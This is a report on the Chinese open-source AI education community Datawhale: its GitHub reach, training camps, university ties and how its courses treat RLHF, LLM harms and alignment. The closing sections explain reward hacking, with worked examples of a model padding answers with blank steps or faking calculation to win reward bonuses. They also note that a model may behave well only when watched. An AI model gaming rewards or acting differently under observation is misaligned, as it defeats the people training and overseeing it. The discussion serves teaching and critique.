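# Datawhale's reach in Chinese AI education and what its courses teach about alignment

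## What is Datawhale, and how many people does it reach?

Datawhale is a Chinese community, started in 2018, that writes free courses on artificial intelligence and publishes them on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. On its GitHub profile, Datawhale calls itself "a group of idealists with an open-source ethos and a spirit of exploration", and its motto is "for the learner". Most of the courses are in Chinese and suit beginners. They range from the mathematics of classical machine learning to programming with AI assistants, but the most popular ones now cover large language models (LLMs). Developers train these neural networks on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, then usually train them further to follow instructions.

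Datawhale's founder is Fan Jingjing (范晶晶), according to 日照新闻网's *每日互动推动开源生态持续生长 为AI产业高质量发展注入新动能* (2026), a local news site's account of an open class in Hangzhou on 18 October 2026. At the class, Fan signed an agreement with Sun Xiaolei, the founder of DeepSeek.club, a third-party community of developers around the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The two communities opened a joint learning centre the same day. Datawhale's summer camp alone has drawn more than 100,000 people, according to its operations director, Gan Yuanqi, whose speech at a business forum in June 2026 is covered in 许 (2026), *Datawhale运营总监甘元琦：AI时代，协同与生态构建是人才培养的必然选项*.

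Datawhale has a founder, a management role and a growing set of partnerships, so it is more organized than a loose group of hobbyists. Its legal status is less clear. The profile describes it as an "open source organization", which doesn't specify a legal form, and lists no parent company, foundation or source of income.

Volunteers write the courses. At the end of March 2026, Datawhale's profile linked to about 290 GitHub accounts under the heading "Family". Most courses have far fewer authors. 123 accounts have contributed to the largest, hello-agents, and 14 to easy-rl, an older course on reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding the behaviour one wants).

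One of the small recent courses, diy-llm, covers every stage of building a language model. Its short description lists "alignment" among the topics, with RLHF as one of the methods. *Alignment* is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when it is more capable than they are. *RLHF*, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model towards answers that people prefer, usually using a second model trained to predict those preferences. *LLM harms* are the damage language models do in use, such as biased or toxic output, disinformation and loss of privacy.

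### From proposal to study group

Each Datawhale course has its own repository, a public project folder on GitHub that holds the text, code and change history. For people who want to start a course, the profile links to a guide to open-source work at Datawhale and a list of subjects not yet covered. People who want to improve an existing course can write to a contact on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service.

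The Open-source Project Management Committee oversees Datawhale's projects. Ecosyste.ms, a service that indexes open-source software, dates the committee's repository to 31 October 2021, three years after the community began. In July 2024 the repository had 106 open issues, which are threads where users raise tasks, faults or proposals. That suggests the committee was fairly busy, although some issues may have been open only because nobody had closed them.

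Datawhale can use its open courses for group learning (组队学习), scheduled study groups in which volunteers guide a cohort through one course. According to the README of its *team-learning-data-mining* repository, the community keeps the study-group plan in one repository and the materials for programming, data mining, language processing, computer vision, recommender systems and reinforcement learning in others.

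The fullest description of how a group runs is in SourcePulse's *team-learning*, a machine-written summary of the planning repository. A group lasts 14 to 20 days. Members study the materials and video lectures on their own, report their progress through a small app, review one another's work and put questions to the community. Some also write a technical blog post. Organisers can remove a member who misses the check-ins, and the member may then forfeit a "supervision fee". As in a commitment contract, the short deadline, the witnesses and the risk of losing a little money should lead more people to finish than a free web page would, but the summary gives no completion rate to confirm this. The repository had also gone two years without a change when it was summarised, so the rules may well be different now.

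### The largest courses

A GitHub star is a bookmark. Each logged-in user can give a repository one star, and the total is public. The star count is the only measure that exists for every Datawhale course, so people often use it as a proxy for reach.

The table below covers nine of the largest repositories. Six of the star counts are from Star History, a website that charts GitHub stars over time, on its pages for *datawhalechina/hello-agents*, *datawhalechina/self-llm*, *datawhalechina/easy-vibe*, *datawhalechina/llm-universe*, *datawhalechina/leedl-tutorial* and *datawhalechina/easy-rl*. The other three are from Datawhale's profile at the end of March 2026, which has totals but no weekly figures. Each long-run average is the repository's total divided by its age.

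| Repository | Subject | Stars | Date of count | New stars a week at that date | Average a week since opening | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hello-agents | Building AI agents | 86,500 | 9 Nov 2026 | 834 | about 1,400 | Star History |
| self-llm | Adapting and running open models | 32,500 | 19 Oct 2026 | 90 | about 210 | Star History |
| happy-llm | Building a language model from scratch | 28,100 | End of Mar 2026 | – | – | Datawhale |
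| pumpkin-book | The formulas in a Chinese machine-learning textbook | 25,700 | End of Mar 2026 | – | – | Datawhale |
| llm-cookbook | Chinese version of Andrew Ng's LLM courses | 23,700 | End of Mar 2026 | – | – | Datawhale |
| easy-vibe | Making software by instructing an AI | 20,400 | 16 Nov 2026 | 71 | about 420 | Star History |
| leedl-tutorial | Hung-yi Lee's deep-learning course | 16,500 | 16 Apr 2026 | 5 | about 47 | Star History |
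| llm-universe | Building applications on LLMs | 14,300 | 23 Nov 2026 | 38 | about 90 | Star History |
| easy-rl | Reinforcement learning | 14,000 | 15 Apr 2026 | 10 | about 47 | Star History |

Nearly a third of the stars in the table belong to hello-agents, a course on building agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps. Its repository, one of the youngest in the table, opened on 7 September 2025 and had 19,751 stars five months later, according to Ecosyste.ms. The count was about 32,200 at the end of March 2026 and 86,500 in November, when Star History ranked it 192nd among all GitHub repositories. Growth has slowed since the spring, but the course is still gaining stars much faster than any other with a weekly figure.

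Part of this rise was probably self-reinforcing. GitHub publishes a daily list of repositories that are attracting attention, and hello-agents was on it for a total of 35 days, ranking first among Python projects on 10 December 2025. The list shows a course to programmers who were not looking for one, and some of them will star it and move on. The history of easy-vibe looks similar. It grew from 4,778 stars at the end of March 2026 to 20,400 in mid-November, an average gain of about 470 a week, but by the end of that period it was adding only 71 a week.

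Many of Datawhale's repositories have far fewer stars than its most popular ones. Its profile had 193 repositories at the end of March 2026, and six of the ten it had updated most recently had fewer than 150 stars. The course with RLHF in its description, diy-llm, had 262 stars, less than a hundredth as many as hello-agents had at the time. A learner who comes to Datawhale through its famous courses might never hear of diy-llm.

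### How large is large?

For scale, 114 prominent open-source projects for developing language models averaged nearly 30,000 stars each, according to a September 2025 study by Kaiyuanshe, a Chinese open-source alliance, and Nadia Jiang's team at Ant Group, the Chinese financial technology company. Jiang and Emily Chen, both of Kaiyuanshe, presented the figure in *Trends and Insights of China Open Source Ecosystem in AI Era*, a talk that the Open Source Initiative hosts on its website.

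By that measure, hello-agents has almost three times the average. Self-llm is a little above it, and the other seven courses in the table are below it, happy-llm by a small margin. This is a strong showing because the average covers some of the most influential projects in the field. The study selected these 114 projects using OpenRank, a scoring system that rates a project's influence by how much people collaborate on it.

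The comparison is still rough. The study is more than a year older than the newest Datawhale counts, and star totals have risen since. A mean is also a poor guide to the typical project when a few very large projects raise it. Despite the talk's title, the 114 projects are not a Chinese peer group. Among contributors with a known location, developers in the United States made 37.4% of the contributions and developers in China made 18.7%.

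A course can match a major piece of software in stars while having a much smaller community working on it. More than 360,000 GitHub accounts had raised an issue or proposed a change in the 114 projects, an average of at least 3,100 per project, whereas Hello-agents has 123 contributors. The figures do not measure quite the same thing, because GitHub does not normally count someone who only reports a fault as a contributor. But a gap that large fits what one would expect of a textbook, which far more people keep than write.

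### What a star can show

The nine courses in the table have about 261,700 stars between them, but one person can star all nine, and someone who likes one Datawhale course is likely to read another. The stars therefore come from roughly 86,500 to 261,700 accounts. There would be 86,500 if everyone who starred a smaller course had also starred hello-agents, and 261,700 if no account had starred more than one course. The range is approximate because the counts are from different months, and the totals alone can't narrow it further.

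Chen and Jiang estimate that China has about 4 million active open-source developers. If every account behind those stars belonged to one of them, Datawhale's nine courses would have reached between 2% and 7% of that population. This assumption is certainly not exactly true, since many of Datawhale's readers must be students who have never contributed to a project, and some live outside China. Stars don't show a user's country, and easy-vibe now has an English description. The calculation still gives a rough order of magnitude, which is that of a well-known resource in a large profession.

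Stars also accumulate, because they stay in place until the user removes them, so an old course can keep its rank long after its readers have moved on. In April 2026 leedl-tutorial was gaining about 5 stars a week against a long-run average of 47, and easy-rl about 10. Self-llm, second in the table, went from 29,400 to 32,500 between the end of March and mid-October, while hello-agents gained more than 54,000 between the end of March and early November. Weekly figures are a better guide to what Chinese learners are taking up now, and they are much higher for agents than for other topics. But a weekly figure covers only seven days, and a low one does not prove that people have stopped reading, since a university class could work through easy-rl every autumn without adding a star.

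Forking or watching a GitHub repository takes a little more effort than starring it. A fork is a personal copy, which people make to run the code, change it or propose a correction. Hello-agents had 10,800 forks in November 2026, one for every eight stars. Leedl-tutorial had 3,100, or nearly one for every five, so the older course seems somewhat less far behind in forks than in stars. People who watch a repository get notices of new activity, but few users do this. In February 2026, hello-agents had 77 watchers and 19,751 stars. I would not read much into the number of watchers, because notices from a busy project are a nuisance and students have little use for them. These counts also don't show whether anyone finished a chapter.

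They also leave out many readers. Several courses have their own websites, and leedl-tutorial is available as a PDF, so people can read them without a GitHub account.

Datawhale keeps an official mirror of its projects on GitCode, a Chinese code-hosting site. Around June 2026 the whole mirror had 1,170 stars and 150 forks. The Hello-agents course had 383 stars there, while on GitHub it had already passed 32,000 by the end of March, more than 80 times as many. Chinese programmers use GitHub in large numbers and probably star a project where it was first hosted, so the low GitCode count doesn't show that the course has few readers in China. The mirror also had 18,100 downloads, or about 15 for every star. Some of these are repeat or automated downloads, but many people who download the material seem not to star it. Habits may be quite different on GitHub, so there is no good reason to apply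 the same ratio there.

Much of Datawhale's audience may not use code-hosting sites. The GitCode page invites readers to follow the community's public account on WeChat, where a Chinese organisation of this sort would normally publish its news and articles. Neither that page nor the GitHub profile lists follower counts for WeChat, the question-and-answer site Zhihu or the video site Bilibili. Enrolment figures for the study groups would be the best evidence, since checking in for two weeks takes more effort than clicking a button, but the descriptions of group learning from Datawhale and SourcePulse don't include any.

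## What part does Datawhale play in training China's AI workforce?

Besides writing courses, Datawhale runs programmes meant to take a learner from a first lesson to paid work. Gan Yuanqi, the operations director, described five stages of this route in the June 2026 speech: study, practice, competition, certification and use. Gan also manages Datawhale's relations with universities and was inviting the audience to work with it, so the speech was partly a sales pitch. It is still the fullest public description of the programmes, and most of the figures for them come from Gan.

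### From a first lesson to paid work

Beginners can start alone with a training plan that Datawhale links from its GitHub profile. For universities, Datawhale built a general AI course called "Open 1+X" with Zhihai (智海), a Zhejiang University platform. 陈 (2023), in *人工智能及其交叉人才培养*, presented Zhihai as a platform for AI research and teaching. Zhejiang University already has its own series of 25 textbooks on theory and 11 on applications, according to Peking University's *Zhejiang University’s High-level AI Textbook Series*. Datawhale probably adds a supply of current projects and a community of people to study with. Gan said one reason to join is that studying with others relieves loneliness.

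To give learners practice, Datawhale holds an AI Camp every quarter with ModelScope, Alibaba's site for sharing open models. The partnership has lasted three years. Participants build applications, enter contests and can earn certificates, so one camp covers three of Gan's five stages. Datawhale also runs an online summer camp, which Gan called the largest of its kind in China.

The main competition is a hackathon league for universities. Datawhale and ModelScope launched a contest at the start of 2026 and received more than 400 AI applications. An Alibaba vice-president helped present the prizes, and Gan said several teams later raised over a million yuan (about $140,000) in investment. A much larger contest, the World AI Open Source Competition (GOAI), took place in Hangzhou that summer. 郭 (2026) reported in *首届世界人工智能开源大赛颁奖仪式举行* that it drew 2,999 first-round entries from 91 countries and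 regions. GOAI was open to companies as well as students, so 400 entries is respectable for a student league.

"Use" is the vaguest stage. Gan's evidence for it is the funded teams and an offer to business students. Gan says these students have real problems to solve and Datawhale can connect them with people and tools. Alibaba has a commercial reason to support the camps, because people who practise and compete on ModelScope learn to work with its models.

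### 100,000 people and 3,000 universities

Gan's best-known figure is ambiguous in Chinese. The phrase 连续三年超过10万人参与 could mean that the summer camp had more than 100,000 participants in each of three years, or more than 100,000 over the three years combined. "Three years running" slightly favours a yearly figure, but the size of Datawhale's other events fits a total better. Its spring camp drew nearly 20,000 people in 2025, according to Datawhale's *去年春季近2万人参与的AI春训营,正式启航!* (2026), and a March 2026 event across 14 cities had almost 3,000 sign-ups, according to the headline of Sohu's *14个城市联动,近3000人报名,这场「用虾大会」总结来了!* (2026). A three-year total of 100,000 would mean the summer camp averaged about 33,000 people a year, less than twice the size of the spring camp, while a yearly figure of 100,000 would make it at least five times as large. Long holidays could explain a gap that big, so either reading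 is possible.

Either number is large relative to China's AI workforce. Shanghai has nearly 300,000 AI workers, about a third of the national total, according to *活力中国调研行丨加快探索人工智能顶尖人才培养新路* (仇, 龚 and 孙, 2026). That implies roughly 900,000 nationwide. A camp of 33,000 people would equal about 4% of that workforce, and one of 100,000 about 11%. But most participants are presumably students, many will never work in AI, and "participated" may mean only that they signed up.

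Gan says the camp also "connects" more than 3,000 universities. In June 2024 the Ministry of Education counted 3,117 institutions of higher education, of which 1,308 were undergraduate institutions and the rest were vocational colleges and colleges for adults. Taken literally, Gan's figure would cover nearly every institution in the country, unless it includes foreign ones. Datawhale most likely counted each university that at least one participant named on a form. With 100,000 participants, that would average about 33 people per institution. The hackathon contest suggests that such links are loose, because it had only about 400 entries. Even if each had come from a different university, only about one in seven of the 3,000 would have entered.

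Some links involve the university itself, but these can be slight too. On 19 April 2025, Datawhale helped organise a two-hour introduction to DeepSeek at Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University, as part of an "AI+X University Tour". The listing, XJTLU's *DeepSeek Basic Tutorial* (2025), set no limit on enrolment. Such a session may be useful to those who attend, but it is much less substantial than a course for credit.

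In the speech, 许 also cited an alliance for "AI+X" education, founded in Nanjing in March 2026, which already had 200 universities and 100 other partners. 许 did not explain Datawhale's role in it or what members have to do. Gan's target for 2026 was to work with 100 universities and 50 technology companies and to open learning centres in at least 15 cities. Datawhale would not need to aim for 100 universities if it already had working ties with 3,000, so Gan's target is probably the better guide to how many serious partnerships it expects to have.

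A much smaller alliance than the Nanjing one began in Guangzhou a few months earlier, under the guidance of the Ministry of Education. It has 17 universities and eight companies and research institutes, with a secretariat at Tsinghua University, according to EHangzhou's *AI open alliance launched to pool resources for innovation and application* (2025). Its founders include several of China's strongest universities. Membership of the Nanjing alliance must be easier to get, and membership alone is weak evidence of what students learn.

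Besides its technical work with universities, Datawhale helped found a group of 71 universities in Zhejiang province in November 2026. The group will share AI resources for ideological and political education, a compulsory part of Chinese degrees. 杭州网's launch report, *浙江高校“新时代真理的味道 开源共生”AI思政育人共同体正式成立* (2026), lists Datawhale among "AI innovation enterprises", although it is a volunteer community.

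### The OPC standard

Datawhale wants to train workers who can use AI to deliver a complete piece of work alone. It calls this kind of worker OPC, short for "One Person Capability." Gan argues that if AI now writes much of the code and tunes the models, knowing how to do those things is worth less, and the scarce skill is choosing a real problem and solving it. Gan compared this with finance, which many managers understand but few can use to change a business decision.

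The standard has nine levels in three tiers, called Learner, Builder and Creator. Hangzhou Dianzi University leads its development, with partners that include Datawhale, the AI company SenseTime, a city-owned recruitment group and the Communist Party's organisation department in Hangzhou's West Lake District. They issued a trial version in June 2026 and formally began making it a "group standard" in November, according to 张 (2026), in *杭电亮相互联网大会 牵头人工智能OPC人才能力模型团体标准研制*. In China, associations issue group standards and compliance is voluntary, so employers would be free to ignore it.

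West Lake District already uses the idea, having opened a special OPC route in its scheme for recognising skilled workers. Assessors consider how often other people use a candidate's code, as well as the candidate's community influence and open-source contributions. This is the most concrete effect of the OPC work so far. It also puts Datawhale in an awkward position, because Datawhale helps write the standard, teaches people who may want to meet it and hosts projects where they can make contributions that could count towards it. If "influence" includes GitHub stars, a popular tutorial could count for more than a difficult piece of engineering.

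The public descriptions don't give enough detail to tell whether any level tests knowledge of safety. 张 mentions six dimensions of ability, and the evidence a candidate must show for each level, but doesn't name the dimensions. The three criteria listed for West Lake District all concern output and reputation. Adding safety would not be hard. Beihang University's compulsory introduction to AI, for example, includes discussion of AI safety and ethics (浙江日报, 2025).

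The government's standard for AI engineers, 人力资源社会保障部、工业和信息化部's *人工智能工程技术人员国家职业技术技能标准* (2021), has three grades and a published table of how much each part counts, so anyone can check what it tests. OPC covers a wider group, including people who build with AI but are not engineers. The abbreviation may confuse employers because it also stands for "one-person company", as in 广西电子商务企业联合会's *人工智能 OPC 创业导师专业能力评价指南* (2026), a draft standard for people who mentor founders.

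### A school in Hangzhou

Datawhale's closest tie to a university is also with Hangzhou Dianzi. In April 2026 the university opened a school that *一场开源大赛，照见高校AI人才培养之变* (夏, 2026) describes as China's first for the open-source AI ecosystem. Datawhale's founder, Fan Jingjing, who entered the university as a graduate student in 2016, helped set up the school. Fan argues that open source lets students work on real industrial problems at the same time as professional engineers.

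Fan also leads a company called Kejing (科鲸). In a graduation speech that June, the university's president, Chen Jiming, praised him for leading it into a group of five rising Hangzhou technology firms (王, 2026, *70周年校庆之际 杭电校长毕业典礼上抛出特别“考题”*). The second character of the company's name means "whale", which hints at a connection with Datawhale, but Chen did not describe one. It is unclear whether the company pays for the community's work or profits from it.

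The October open class at which Fan signed the agreement with DeepSeek.club was the school's first. The two communities organised it with the data company 每日互动 and held it in a business park. According to 日照新闻网, whose account reads like publicity for 每日互动, the school's founding dean spoke about open-source communities, and an official from an open-source foundation spoke about their economic and strategic value. Yu Fengfeng, a vice-president of 每日互动, advised companies to use cheaper models for simpler tasks, and the developer HunterBown explained how programmers in different places had traced a caching fault together. A fan meeting for HunterBown followed. The afternoon was closer to an industry meetup than to a university class, though it may well have been useful. Yu, whose company co-hosted the event, also became a lecturer at the school.

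### What happens to the learners

There appear to be no public figures on the important results of Datawhale's camps, which are who finishes, what they can do afterwards and where they go. Most people who enrol in free online courses don't finish them, so the number who completed a summer camp could be far below the number who joined.

Gan made the most specific claim about careers, that several hackathon teams raised over a million yuan. Gan did not name the teams, at least in Xu's account, and investors might have backed them without the contest. Yu told the open class about factory employees who took a training course and brought in a project worth over 100,000 yuan within two weeks. But Yu was promoting the use of AI in business, and nothing in the story connects the course with Datawhale.

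夏's article has better evidence about students, because it names them and describes their work. Three second-year students from Hangzhou Dianzi reached the GOAI final by training a two-armed robot to stack bowls and fold clothes in simulation. They varied the lighting and the shapes of the objects to diversify the training data, then adapted an open model. A first-year student built a tool that monitors network ports and uses DeepSeek to help analyse delays. More than 100 teams from the university entered the contest, and four reached the final. These achievements should not be credited to Datawhale, because the new school was only three months old when the contest began. The university already had a long tradition of student competitions, and the robot team came from its underwater robotics club. The university had also promised winners the same recognition as a top national prize.

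Just as little is known about research careers or the later jobs of Datawhale's contributors. The contributors' jobs would be fairly easy to trace, because some of the accounts under "Family" on Datawhale's GitHub profile probably give an employer or link to a personal page. A researcher could count how many joined AI companies and check whether they did so before or after writing a course. University reading lists would show how many lecturers assign Datawhale's books. Until someone does this work, the claim that Datawhale supplies Chinese AI companies with staff is a guess, though it may be true.

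Smaller institutions do report outcomes. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, which the Ministry of Education and the city set up less than two years before July 2026, has about 520 students. It has produced its first doctoral graduates and 26 start-ups with a combined valuation of over 4 billion yuan, according to 仇 and colleagues. These figures are also promotional, and the institute picks its students for their promise. But 520 selected students are much easier to track than 100,000 volunteers, which partly excuses Datawhale for not reporting outcomes.

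### Would they have learned anyway?

Gan argues for Datawhale on the grounds that no university can train an AI specialist alone. Students need up-to-date knowledge from open-source communities, strong models from AI companies, real problems from industry, peers and mentors from other places, and recognised credentials. Gan grants that universities are better at scholarship and at forming character over the long term.

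Some evidence supports this. In 2024, Fudan University raised the limit on a new practical AI course from 50 students to 70, and it still filled up at once, according to 复旦大学's *聚焦AI核心领域，E类课硬核亮相* (2024). The course had eight teaching assistants, four or five of whom came to each class to help students with their code. Even a rich university can't easily offer that much help to everyone. The GOAI organisers found that university teams tended to submit systems that worked in a demonstration but failed on unusual inputs, and had little experience of documenting and maintaining open-source projects. Contributing to a Datawhale repository would at least give students practice in documentation and maintenance.

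But universities can teach at scale when they want to. HDU's *12-University Classroom Collaboration Ignites AI Learning Frenzy!* (2025) describes a course on DeepSeek that Hangzhou Dianzi opened in February 2025, which reached more than 1,700 people across 12 universities. Fudan planned at least 100 AI courses for 2024–25, and Beihang made its introductory AI course compulsory for all undergraduates. Close supervision of practical work seems to be scarce, rather than lessons in general. Datawhale's volunteers provide some of that supervision in the study groups, but a camp with tens of thousands of participants must run into the same shortage of helpers.

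Datawhale may instead mostly attract people who would have learned the material anyway, many of them from another free course. Its summer camps are voluntary, and a student who gives up a holiday to build AI applications is already unusually motivated. Even if Datawhale published how well former participants did, their success would therefore be weak evidence that its courses helped. A fairer test would compare people who joined a study group with similar people who wanted a place but did not get one, or who had only the course text.

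Both accounts are probably right about different students. A student at Zhejiang University has good teachers, textbooks and capable classmates, so Datawhale may save them a few weeks of searching. A student at a vocational college with no AI department might otherwise have no one to ask. If Gan's 3,000 universities are all in mainland China, about 1,700 of them must be vocational or adult colleges, and a free course with a deadline and a study group could make the most difference there. Gan did not say how many of the 100,000 participants came from those colleges, which is the figure that would help most in judging Datawhale's contribution.

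## How much do Datawhale's courses teach about alignment, RLHF and the harms of language models?

Datawhale teaches post-training in detail, covering what developers do to a model after first training it to predict text. It covers the harms of language models mainly in one older course and gives the alignment problem very little space. Learners on hello-agents, the most popular course, can train a small model with reinforcement learning, but they get only a few warnings and one exercise on how a reward can go wrong.

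The table shows how thoroughly the courses cover four subjects. *Application security* means protecting a product built on a model, for instance by screening what users type (moderation) or resisting prompt injection, which is hostile instructions hidden in a model's input. *The alignment problem* here includes reward hacking, where a system gets a high reward without doing the task, as well as deception and the oversight of systems stronger than their overseers. A course "explains" a subject if it describes how the thing works, and learners "practise" it if they do it themselves.

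The grades for so-large-lm are based on the contents list in Datawhale's *Foundation of Large Models* (2023), and those for self-llm are based on the project description in Datawhale's *self-llm*. The grades for hello-agents are based on the contents list in Datawhale's *Hello-Agents* and the text of its reinforcement learning chapter, *Chapter 11 Agentic-RL*. "No title" means that no chapter title names the subject, though a chapter could still discuss it briefly. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a form of reinforcement learning that scores each answer against others to the same question.

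| Course | RLHF and related training | LLM harms | Application security | The alignment problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hello-agents | Practised: fine-tuning and GRPO. Explained: RLHF (ch. 11) | Mentioned (ch. 11) | No title | Mentioned: reward hacking (ch. 11) |
| so-large-lm | Explained: fine-tuning (ch. 7). RLHF: no title | Explained (ch. 9–12) | No title | No title |
| self-llm | Practised: fine-tuning | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |
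| happy-llm, llm-cookbook, easy-rl | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |

The courses in the last row could change this assessment somewhat. Happy-llm and easy-rl may both explain parts of RLHF, and llm-cookbook is the most likely to cover application security, since it is meant for people who build products on language models.

Datawhale doesn't advertise a course devoted to safety. In July 2026 it had 216 repositories, and its profile displayed 15 of them. Those 15 covered subjects such as robots, graphics processors and world models (systems that learn to predict their surroundings), and none was about safety. The profile favours popular and recently updated work, so the other 201 could include a small safety course, but a newcomer would have to search for it.

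### The harms course

So-large-lm is mostly an adaptation of CS324, Stanford's winter 2022 course on large language models. Datawhale also drew on a generative AI course by Hung-yi Lee, and volunteers added newer material. The project's leader, Chen Andong, was a doctoral student in language processing at Harbin Institute of Technology.

Four of its 14 chapters deal with harms or their consequences. Chapter 9 covers social bias and models that work less well for some groups of people. Chapter 10 covers toxic output and false information, chapter 11 covers the law, and chapter 12 covers the environment, including how to estimate emissions from training a model.

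Stanford CS324's *harms 1*, the lecture behind chapter 9, lists eight kinds of harm, and Datawhale's chapter titles clearly cover six of them. The other two are security and privacy risks, and the centralisation of power. Datawhale's introduction to the course promises to cover security and privacy, so other chapters may discuss them. The introduction doesn't mention centralisation, which is a pity, because this harm concerns who controls the strongest models and so is the most closely related of the eight to whose aims they serve.

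The Stanford material is good on how hard it is to measure harm. CS324's *harms 2*, the lecture behind chapter 10, discusses Perspective API, a tool that scores how toxic a text is. The tool gave a low score to "I hope you lose your right arm" but scored a sentence about reading Dostoevsky's *The Idiot* at 86% and "He's gay" at 78%. It ignores social context and had apparently learned to associate some words with abuse.

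This example also matters for alignment, because the reward model in RLHF is a learned scorer too. A developer who trained a language model to minimise that toxicity score would get a model that avoided Dostoevsky but could still wish injury on people. A learner who took both so-large-lm and hello-agents would know enough to see the connection.

CS324 was taught almost a year before ChatGPT came out and made RLHF famous, which explains much of what the course leaves out. Its chapter on adapting models lists probing and several kinds of fine-tuning, but not RLHF. The harms it covers are also mostly those of a model that produces text. Datawhale has since added a chapter on agents, with a section on their "challenges and opportunities", but learners would need more than that to understand what can go wrong when a model sends emails or runs code.

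### How Datawhale explains RLHF

Chapter 11 of hello-agents presents RLHF in three steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on questions with good answers to make those answers more probable. This teaches it to follow instructions, but it can only imitate the examples.

The second step is the reward model. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one, and a second model learns to give each answer a score, r, that agrees with their choices. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

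loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

where σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the difference is 1. The reward model is then treating the human choice as 73% likely, and the loss is 0.31. With the scores the wrong way round, the probability falls to 27% and the loss rises to 1.31, so training pushes the two scores apart in the right direction.

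The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same loss as 2 and 1. A reward model therefore learns which of two answers people liked more, but not whether either was good. If both answers contain the same mistake, the comparison can't teach the model that it is a mistake.

In the third step, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to maximise

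average reward − β × divergence

The divergence measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Suppose a change in style raises the average reward from 2 to 2.5 at a divergence of 4. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.4 and the change improves the overall score by 0.1, but with β at 0.2, the penalty is 0.8 and the change lowers the score by 0.3. The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those it has seen, and a language model that moves too far from its starting point may produce odd answers that score well by accident.

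Collecting human comparisons is expensive, so Datawhale also describes a cheaper method in which a strong model such as GPT-4 ranks the answers. It reports that this works about as well as human feedback, or better. The model doing the ranking is usually more capable than the one being trained. The chapter doesn't discuss the hard case for alignment, in which people or weaker models must judge a system that knows more than they do.

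### GRPO on four answers

Learners run GRPO on Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model from Alibaba. Their data is GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems with 7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing. They fine-tune the model first, which takes 30 to 60 minutes on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory. Datawhale tells them to expect the model to get 40–50% of the test problems right after fine-tuning and 60–70% after reinforcement learning.

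The model writes several answers to each problem, and a short program scores them. Suppose it writes four answers, only the first and last are correct, and the program gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The scores are 1, 0, 0, 1, and their mean is 0.5. Subtracting the mean gives +0.5, −0.5, −0.5, +0.5, so training makes the first and last answers more probable and the other two less probable.

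Datawhale's version only subtracts the mean. The original version of GRPO, which DeepSeek published in 2024, also divides by the group's standard deviation, which is 0.5 here, so the results become +1, −1, −1, +1. In both versions, a problem that the model always gets right or always gets wrong contributes nothing, because every answer's reward equals the mean.

The method is appealing because it uses the group's average in place of the separate model that older methods such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) needed to predict how well an answer would do. It also needs no human preferences when a program can check the answer, as in arithmetic. Learners therefore read about RLHF but practise reinforcement learning without human feedback.

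### Whose aims does the reward capture?

The question of who chose the reward and what it leaves out hardly comes up with arithmetic, because everyone agrees that 48 + 24 should be 72. A learner can finish the whole exercise, tune every setting and watch the accuracy rise without considering it. That makes GSM8K a sensible dataset for beginners but a poor introduction to alignment.

The question also comes up implicitly in another of the chapter's examples, where an agent reviews the quality of some code on GitHub. The agent earns 0.1 for fetching the list of files, 0.1 for reading the main ones, 0.2 for a reasonable analysis and 0.6 for a good report. Four-fifths of the reward therefore depends on somebody's idea of "reasonable" and "good", and a company that wants to ship quickly might judge a report differently from the people whose data the code handles. Datawhale doesn't discuss who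 would award these scores.

The chapter does cover some ways rewards can go wrong. Datawhale describes reward hacking as a fault of badly designed rewards, and in one exercise learners give examples of it and design defences. Datawhale also tells learners to read the model's answers themselves, because accuracy can rise while the reasoning gets worse. This is useful practice, but a learner who skips the exercises will see reward hacking mentioned only briefly.

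Datawhale's own reward functions would make good examples. One adds 0.1 to a correct answer's reward for each reasoning step it detects, and another subtracts 0.001 for each character beyond a target length. If a learner combines them at those values, an extra step raises the total reward as long as it takes fewer than 100 characters, and an empty line labelled "Step 4:" takes about eight. The model could therefore increase its reward by adding blank steps, although the divergence penalty would discourage this. Datawhale does warn that the step bonus may produce redundant steps.

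Another flaw, which is easier to miss, is that the sample code for writing one's own reward adds 0.1 to any answer that contains a number and either the word "step" or an equals sign, even if the answer is wrong. If four answers are all far off and only one earns this bonus, their scores are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0. DeepSeek's version of GRPO would turn that 0.1 into about +1.7, a stronger push than the correct answers got in the earlier example. The model would learn to look as if it were calculating. Datawhale doesn't point this out, but a teacher could build a good lesson on it.

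Datawhale's use of the word "alignment" may give learners a narrow idea of the problem. It describes post-training as the stage that will "align the model with human preferences and values", and the description of diy-llm uses the word similarly. Engineers normally use the word this way, but a learner could conclude that a model is aligned once it has been through post-training. Chapter 11 doesn't cover the possibility that a model behaves well in training because it is being watched, which is a large part of why alignment researchers doubt that RLHF is enough.

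None of the 16 chapter titles in hello-agents mentions safety, security or harms. The optional chapters include one on agents that improve themselves and one on agents that browse the web, which has a part on "anti-bot practice". Both subjects raise questions about control and permission. The chapters may well address these questions, but their short summaries mention only methods and projects.

### Are these the skills that alignment research needs?

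One could reply that Datawhale already teaches the practical half of alignment. Researchers who study reward hacking write reward functions, train models against them and work out from the results what the models learned. Unlike most people who have only read about alignment, someone who has finished chapter 11 can do all of this on a small scale, and could test the equals-sign flaw on their own computer in an afternoon.

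RLHF can also reasonably be called an alignment method. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it emerged mainly to solve problems whose goals are hard to specify, which is close to the definition of the alignment problem. Manning, the book's publisher, adds in its summary of the first chapter that the method "relies on proxy rewards", meaning scores that stand in for what people want. A learner who understands both points has a fair grasp of why alignment is difficult.

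The reply is right only about learners who go on to do safety research, and there is no reason to think that many will. Learners can use the same skills to make a travel assistant book more hotels. Hello-agents is a course for people who want to build applications, and its optional chapters include interview questions for agent jobs. Most of its readers may never study alignment beyond what the course itself includes.

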